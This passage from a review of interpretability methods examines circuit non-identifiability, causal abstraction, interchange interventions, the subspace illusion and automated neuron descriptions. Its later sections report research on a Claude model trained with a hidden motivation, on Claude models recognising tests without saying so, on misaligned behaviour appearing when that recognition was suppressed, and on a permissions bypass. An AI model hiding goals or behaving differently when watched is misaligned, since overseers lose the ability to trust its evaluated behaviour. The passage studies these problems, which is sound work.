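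The comparison determines what the test can establish. A fully random network helps to show whether training made a difference, while randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on that block. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would do as well on arbitrary categories. None of these comparisons can distinguish between two rival explanations of the same trained network, since both may do much better than any explanation of a random one.

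The paper therefore treats the choice between rivals as a separate problem. It proposes that researchers regard an explanation as a statistical estimate, and it distinguishes four ways in which such an estimate can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the random seed, the sample of data or other details of the analysis.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
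- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can find some information and concludes that the network computes it.

More data and better statistics reduce estimation error but do not cure non-identifiability. The paper illustrates this with a network that has one input, *X*, equal to 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting everything outside it to 0:

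| Circuit | Output matches the model | Matches when A is forced to 1 | Matches when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Only if *X* = 0 | Never | Never |
| A only | Always | Always | Only if *X* = 1 |
| B only | Always | Only if *X* = 1 | Always |
| A and B | Always | Always | Always |

The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it cannot match the model when A or B is forced to 1. The other three circuits pass the ordinary faithfulness test. Only the circuit containing both A and B passes all three tests, so the added interventions make the explanation identifiable. A preference for small circuits would rule out that circuit and leave a tie between the two incomplete ones, A alone and B alone, which are mirror images of each other.

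Adding questions to a test never lets more explanations pass, so richer interventions are the natural way to deal with redundant mechanisms. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. If several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set. With only the ordinary test, the right conclusion about the example would be that either pathway is sufficient. The paper also recommends reporting how much results vary across seeds, datasets and choices of method, except in exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses.

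### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

The comparison holds only for explanations that agree on everything their users care about. Explanations 1 and 2 of the XOR network agree on every ordinary input, so either can be used to predict outputs, but someone who wanted to change the network's behaviour by editing P would need to know which one was right. Explanations that fit the same data can also diverge on new inputs, and a safety argument may depend on those inputs. Anyone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm needs identifiability,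 because without it the evidence cannot single out that algorithm.

Another reply is to choose the simplest candidate. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Minimum description length is a more principled measure of simplicity and could break some ties, but it can't choose between mirror-image explanations because their descriptions are equally long.

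Sun and Toneva avoid the choice by asking whether two models share an interpretation, whatever it may be. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This shifts the comparison from individual circuits, which may not be unique, to whole sets of implementations. Their procedure estimates equivalence as follows:

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
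2. Check whether the first model's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the second model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Make the same check starting from the second model.
4. Repeat both checks *n* times and count the number of times, *s*, that a model is at least as close to its own variant.

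The resulting score, called congruity, is $1 - |s/n - 1|$. If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

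The next experiment used indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of various sizes use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that shares its interpretation. But the two families also differ in architecture and training data, so the algorithm may not be the only reason for the low score between them. The list-checking experiment is stronger evidence on this point because networks with the same algorithm had different architectures.

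Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect similar activations to similar interpretations. If two models' activations differ by more than the error terms allow, their interpretations must differ too. The guarantee that similar activations imply similar interpretations is weaker. Its bound grows as each interpretation's implementations become more varied, so similar activations are weak evidence about an interpretation so vague that very different networks implement it.

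The method does not fully avoid the identifiability problem. To make variants of a language model, a researcher must already know which components lie outside the circuit, and Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits. If another circuit passes the same tests, using it instead would produce different variants and possibly a different score.

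## Causal abstraction and the proof that it can be trivial

Explanations 1 and 2 of the XOR network led to opposite predictions about the effect of copying neuron P's activation from one run into another. Causal abstraction defines a correct explanation by whether predictions of this kind hold. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have the same effects. Barez and colleagues present causal abstraction as a way to decide when a description such as "this head implements copying" is correct.

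Beckers and Halpern published an influential definition in 2019, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to neural networks. They treat both the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. To intervene is to override a rule, for example by fixing a variable at some value. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if

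$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that $\omega$ can translate. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate first and intervene on the algorithm, and should arrive at the same state either way. (*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) restates this condition in category theory.)

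In the basic version, *constructive* abstraction, $\tau$ simplifies the network by ignoring some neurons, grouping the others so that each group stands for one variable of the algorithm, and mapping many activation patterns of a group to the same value of its variable.

### One interchange intervention by hand

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer for (△, △, △, □) is "no", because only the first pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second pair matches, then answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

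A small network, adapted from one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), does the same task. Let △ be 0 and □ be 1, and call the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c).$$

The later layers compute $y = |u - v| - 0.99(u + v)$, where $u = h_1 + h_2$ and $v = h_3 + h_4$, and the network outputs "yes" if $y$ is zero or less. The hypothesis to test is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together encode $B_1$, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ together encode $B_2$.

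An *interchange intervention* tests this by swapping values between two runs:

1. Run the network and the algorithm on a base input, (△, △, △, □). The neurons are (0, 0, 0, 1), so *y* is 0.01 and the network answers "no". In the algorithm, $B_1$ is true and $B_2$ is false, so it also answers "no".
2. Run both on a source input, (□, △, △, △). Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 and 0, and $B_1$ is false.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source run. The neurons are now (1, 0, 0, 1), so *y* is −1.98 and the answer changes to "yes".
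4. Run the algorithm on the base input with $B_1$ from the source run. Both variables are now false, so the answer is "yes".

The two answers agree, so the hypothesis passes this test. A worse hypothesis, that $h_1$ alone encodes $B_1$, would fail if the source began with (△, □). In that case $h_1$ is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, but the algorithm's answer changes to "yes".

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

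$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(b,s) \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\big],$$

where *T* is a set of pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*. If the base and the source were always the same input, IIA would reduce to ordinary accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worked through a version of the task with three shapes, which has 81 possible inputs and therefore 6,561 pairs. They built a network by hand to match the algorithm and confirmed by computer that it passed every test, including those that swap both variables from different sources.

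### Alignment maps and distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

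It outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, if $h_1$ encoded the first input, copying its value from the source to the base should change the output to "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false". If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every test succeeds.

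The function that re-expresses the activations in this way is the *alignment map*, $\phi$. It must be invertible because the researcher applies it, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the map by gradient descent. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and searches for the rotation that makes the network's outputs after swaps best match the algorithm's. In the original version, the researcher chooses how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an extension that learns this number too.

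Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and searched it for $B_1$ and $B_2$. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60 (guessing would give about 0.50). They also tested a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. Its IIA stayed close to 0.50 in every layer, so the method could reject a wrong hypothesis.

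A perfect score was more ambiguous in their second experiment. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a further search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words. Copying both identities has the same effect as copying the relation between them, so the original test could not show whether BERT stored the relation or only the identities, from which it could compute the relation later. The corresponding search failed to find such a split in the hierarchical equality network, which suggests that this network does store the relation.

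### The subspace illusion

A learned map can also find a direction that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. The hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the signal travels through $h_3$. The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second neuron could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

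Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried *x*. But the output changed because variation in the disconnected neuron switched on the dormant one, while $h_3$ stayed the same.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the S-inhibition heads' signal about whether to avoid the first or the second name. They searched first in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the published circuit, and then in the residual stream after that layer. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. In the table, a reduction of 100% eliminates the model's preference for the correct name, and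 a reduction above 100% reverses it.

| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP, and removing a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed a comparable check, with a reduction of 128%. An MLP in GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, which leaves plenty of room for such effects.

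Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the first objection some support, because which direction counts as illusory there depends on the choice of coordinates. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the network's hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal and move the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" to other directions.

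The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss in this way, because a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. The MLP may still contain two signals that normally cancel, and the patch may disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

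Whichever description is right, the patch can produce activations that no ordinary input would. In the toy network, $h_2$ is always zero until the researcher intervenes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls routes that are inactive until an intervention *hidden pathways*. As one safeguard, it considers moving a patched activation to a weighted average of natural ones. In the toy network, this would keep $h_2$ at zero, so the illusory patch would stop working.

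### Why any algorithm can fit any network

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear alignment maps. A small example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how much this can matter. A circuit for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. The output copies $D_2$ and ignores $D_1$.

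This circuit never compares $B_1$ with $B_2$ in a separate last step. But a researcher can choose an alignment map that sets $B_1 = D_1$ and defines $B_2$ as true when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. The map is invertible, since $D_2$ is true exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. For the base input (△, △, △, □), $D_1$ is true and $D_2$ is false, so $B_1$ is true and $B_2$ is false. Copying a false $B_1$ from the source makes both $B_1$ and $B_2$ false. The inverse map then sets $D_2$ to true, and the circuit answers "yes", as the algorithm requires. Every other test also succeeds, because the inverse map performs the comparison that the circuit lacks.

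Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick works in general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function at each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. *Countable inputs.* One could list all the possible inputs, as with strings of text or digital images.
2. *No lost information.* Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
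3. *Reachable outputs.* In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. *Enough room.* The network can assign a separate neuron to each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. *Correct answers.* The network solves the task for every input.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Since the activations in a layer identify the input, the map can work like a lookup table. It finds the input, computes the values of the algorithm's variables for that input, and writes each value into its own coordinate. The spare coordinates store everything else.

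A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may not correspond to any input, such as a record of (△, △, △, □) together with a false $B_1$. The inverse map can convert this combination into activations from which the rest of the network will produce the algorithm's answer, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Since no information is lost between layers, the map at the next layer can recover the record and continue. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce outputs.

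Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that simple definitions of implementing a computation are trivial, because they require little more than some mapping from physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers replied that a system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this precise, but the theorem shows that the requirement excludes very little if the parts can be arbitrary functions of the activations.

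### Experiments with untrained models

The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map: one that leaves the neurons unchanged, a linear one like DAS's, and a non-linear one made from an invertible neural network.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With linear maps, IIA for $B_1$ and $B_2$ fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study, which would suggest that the network no longer holds the two variables there in a usable form. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The most complex map achieved an IIA above 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

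They then tested the IOI task on Pythia language models. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also align the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, although these models never learn the task. The scores for these two were somewhat lower than for their untrained versions.

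Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, which is some evidence that they were detecting something the model had learned. However, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself partly learn the task.

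These results go beyond the theorem, since untrained models violate its fifth assumption. They also vary more than the theorem might suggest, because IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for the rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this case, because the activations seem to contain the object's identity.

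Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran an early version of this control in 2023. Rotations could not raise IIA on small random networks, but they could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, which is reasonable for rotations of small networks but doesn't extend to non-linear maps.

### How far the theorem reaches

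The assumptions are mostly plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost certainly lose no information about the input, though the proof does not account for rounding on real computers. The assumption that no information is lost is less plausible for small networks, where ReLU can erase the difference between two inputs. The third assumption can fail if some tokens can never receive the highest score, but this seems rare in practice. No language model answers every question correctly, but one can apply the theorem to just the inputs that a model gets right.

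More importantly, the theorem does not cover new inputs. Constructing its map requires complete knowledge of the network and every input, which Sutter and colleagues describe as extreme overfitting. In a further IOI experiment, they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and IIA was low. If the map had captured the model's own representation of word order, it should have worked on the new names too.

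Ordinary held-out data is not enough to reveal this problem. The high scores in the main experiments came from test examples that were not used to train the maps but resembled the training examples. To test an alignment for this problem, researchers need inputs that differ from the training examples in ways that are irrelevant to the algorithm, as the names do here.

### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem's construction and makes a high IIA informative again, but it assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. A linear search may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a search with unrestricted maps would succeed even if the variable were not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

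The evidence is mixed on whether networks encode variables linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned clearly non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues also cite language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. The disagreement is partly about what counts as linear. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so a rotation can isolate the plane and swap the whole variable, even though no single direction represents the day.

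Linear maps do not remove every ambiguity either. Makelov and colleagues found the direction in the MLP with a linear search. The mappings that Méloux and colleagues enumerated for XOR passed every interchange test without even a rotation.

The same difficulty arose in an earlier debate about probes. A complex probe can learn to compute a property that the network does not represent, while a simple one can miss a property that it does. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues expect a similar trade-off for alignment maps and advise deciding case by case. Linear maps are sensible when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear.

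### Prediction and generalisation as further tests

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but interpret it differently. They argue that a network does implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some alignment map makes the interventions match, because a researcher can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they say that not every such algorithm is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect those predictions to be right.

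If a child solves hierarchical equality for a pair of shapes and a pair of faces by comparing the two relations, the same method should work for a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If it fails, the original explanation was too broad. A similar test for a language model might find an alignment on questions about whether a price in Canadian dollars lies in a given range, then check whether it still holds for prices in Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

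In this reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard give up the idea that a high IIA is sufficient for a good explanation. They also leave the choice of map open, because they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. They point out that Sutter and colleagues sometimes struggled to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This happened with the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the IOI scores on untrained models were perfect, so we can't rely on the difficulty of learning a map to rule out trivial explanations.

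Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state more exactly what their evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, here applied to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | That the model computes refusal there |
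| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | That they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | That the same change would work on other prompts |

Interchange interventions provide evidence at the second level, for the swaps and inputs the researcher tested. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting three things with any such result: the quantity the researcher is trying to measure, the interventions the claim covers, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The theorem implies that this set is very large when the alignment map is unrestricted.

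To make it smaller, Joshi and colleagues turn to causal representation learning, which studies when data is sufficient to recover hidden variables. Its results typically require the variables to change in enough different ways. One method they describe trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired texts. If the pairs vary enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, no analysis of the data can separate them. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about the model and the texts, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to find out whether those assumptions hold where they want to use the result.

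## Descriptions in words and the test of usefulness

Interchange interventions test a variable that the researcher has defined in advance, but nobody has defined one for every neuron or sparse autoencoder feature in a language model. Researchers instead rely on automated labels, which summarise the texts that activate a component most strongly. A label such as "references to the *Titanic*" is a hypothesis about the component and may be wrong.

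### Scoring a label

There are two common tests, both of which use a judge (usually a language model) that sees the label but not the activations. In *detection*, the judge reads a passage and decides whether the component fires on it. In *simulation*, the judge predicts the activation at every token. A typical score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}$ and the real activations $a$:

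$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, \hat{a})}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_{\hat{a}}}.$$

Both scores depend heavily on which texts the judge sees. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for stories of other voyages or steam engines. In an invented example, such a neuron has an activation of 10 on 20 passages about the *Titanic*, 1 on 180 passages about voyages and steam engines, and 0 on another 9,800. A judge who takes the label "references to the *Titanic*" literally predicts 10 for the first group and 0 for everything else.

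| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Detection, 20 strongest passages against 20 silent ones | 100% |
| Detection, 20 random passages on which the neuron fires against 20 silent ones | 55% on average |
| Simulation, correlation over all 10,000 passages | 0.96 |

In the second test, only about two of the 20 firing passages mention the *Titanic*, so the judge gets 22 of 40 right, barely better than guessing. The correlation is still high because the 20 largest activations account for most of the variation. The label leaves out nine tenths of the passages on which the neuron fires, but this matters only if the model uses the weak activations. A stricter form of simulation tests this by replacing the real activations in the model with the predicted ones and measuring how much worse the model performs.

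A label can also describe a neuron's inputs correctly but miss what the neuron contributes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call this neuron polysemantic, and its automated description never mentions John.

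### Goodfire's tests of neurons

If weak activations hardly matter, labels based on strong ones may be good enough. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue that this is the case for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study from November 2026. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs on every run, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations could still be important on rare inputs, which have little effect on an average over ordinary text.

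They then asked how many functions a neuron has. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and clustered the resulting subcircuits into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This part of the study includes baselines made from random directions in activation space. These baselines are essential because Heap and colleagues obtained good labels even from random networks. If random directions had equally few modes, a low count would be no reason to prefer neurons.

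Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- *Detection.* A judge with the description could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* For strong activations, simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to an estimate of the most that could be repaired.
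- *Writing.* A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative because it measures the effect on the model. Detection against random text is an easy test, because a judge could separate passages about the *Titanic* from random ones with a label as vague as "ships". The writing test can't show that a description is incomplete, since text written from a description of one mode is enough to activate a neuron that has two.

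These results are far more encouraging than earlier ones. According to Cammarata, a 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, whereas preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but warns that the figure depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one job. At the start of training, one neuron detected the letter pair "iy". It grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. A researcher could reasonably count that as one job or several.

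The choice of dataset is another reason for caution. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers want interpretability largely because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. Success on familiar text is weak evidence about those situations. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, glitch tokens (strings that make models behave strangely) and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Shone and Dunlap cite some precedent for this concern, a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. testingthewaters also proposes a minimum standard, that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone does.

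### Translating activations into text

A label describes one component across many inputs, while a newer kind of tool describes a whole activation vector at one token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first turns an activation vector *h* into a passage of text, and the second tries to reconstruct *h* from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to *h*.

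The idea is that if the second model can recover the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward interpretable or faithful text. A passage could help the second model and still mislead a human reader. They do report that the explanations became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation when the context implied it.

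Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditing agent with the tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Anthropic also used the tool to look for cases in which Claude suspects that it is being tested but does not say so. The explanations indicated such suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The contrast is encouraging, but there is no independent record of what the model suspected, and benchmark problems differ from conversations in many other ways.

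The tool sometimes invents details. In one explanation, it wrongly described the context as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A researcher can check that mistake against the text, but a similar mistake about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool's use is also limited by the compute it needs, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

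### Prompt edits as ground truth

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had already run a comparison much like the one testingthewaters later proposed. Nobody knows the true cause of most model behaviour, but anyone can change a prompt and measure what happens. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), does this automatically:

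1. Sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a language model read the responses and flag an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on the behaviour. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how the frequency of the behaviour changes.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

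In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names evidently misled the model.

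Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible, since the agent had chosen to try those edits.

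A second agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also consult one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

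The agents did use the tools' outputs. For the `randomNum` error, the natural language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number between `min` and `max`, which helped. Other outputs were misleading or missed the relevant fact, and overall the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

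This does not show that interpretability in general is useless for prediction. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering, because an agent that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviours in specially trained models. Karvonen and colleagues still argue that a statement in a safety report such as "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it not held that view, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on tool outputs, and separating what the tool revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript.

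### Usefulness or complete understanding

CHIVE judges a tool by what it adds to a task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes guiding much of the field by the same standard. It announced in December that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". Under this approach, researchers choose a proxy task, which is a measurable problem that stands in for a real safety goal, and use it to check whether their work is helping. The paper recommends trying simple methods such as prompting first and designing new ones only if those fail.

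The team's best argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent months improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing what a smaller but still substantial error implied. It learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team also cites a case where very incomplete understanding was useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

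Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information per attempt and can leave false assumptions in place. A real debugger exposes many false assumptions at once. Seeing inside the model in this way matters most when two hypotheses predict the same visible behaviour, as when a model may be scheming. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working on future systems, whereas a fix found by trial and error may fail without warning.

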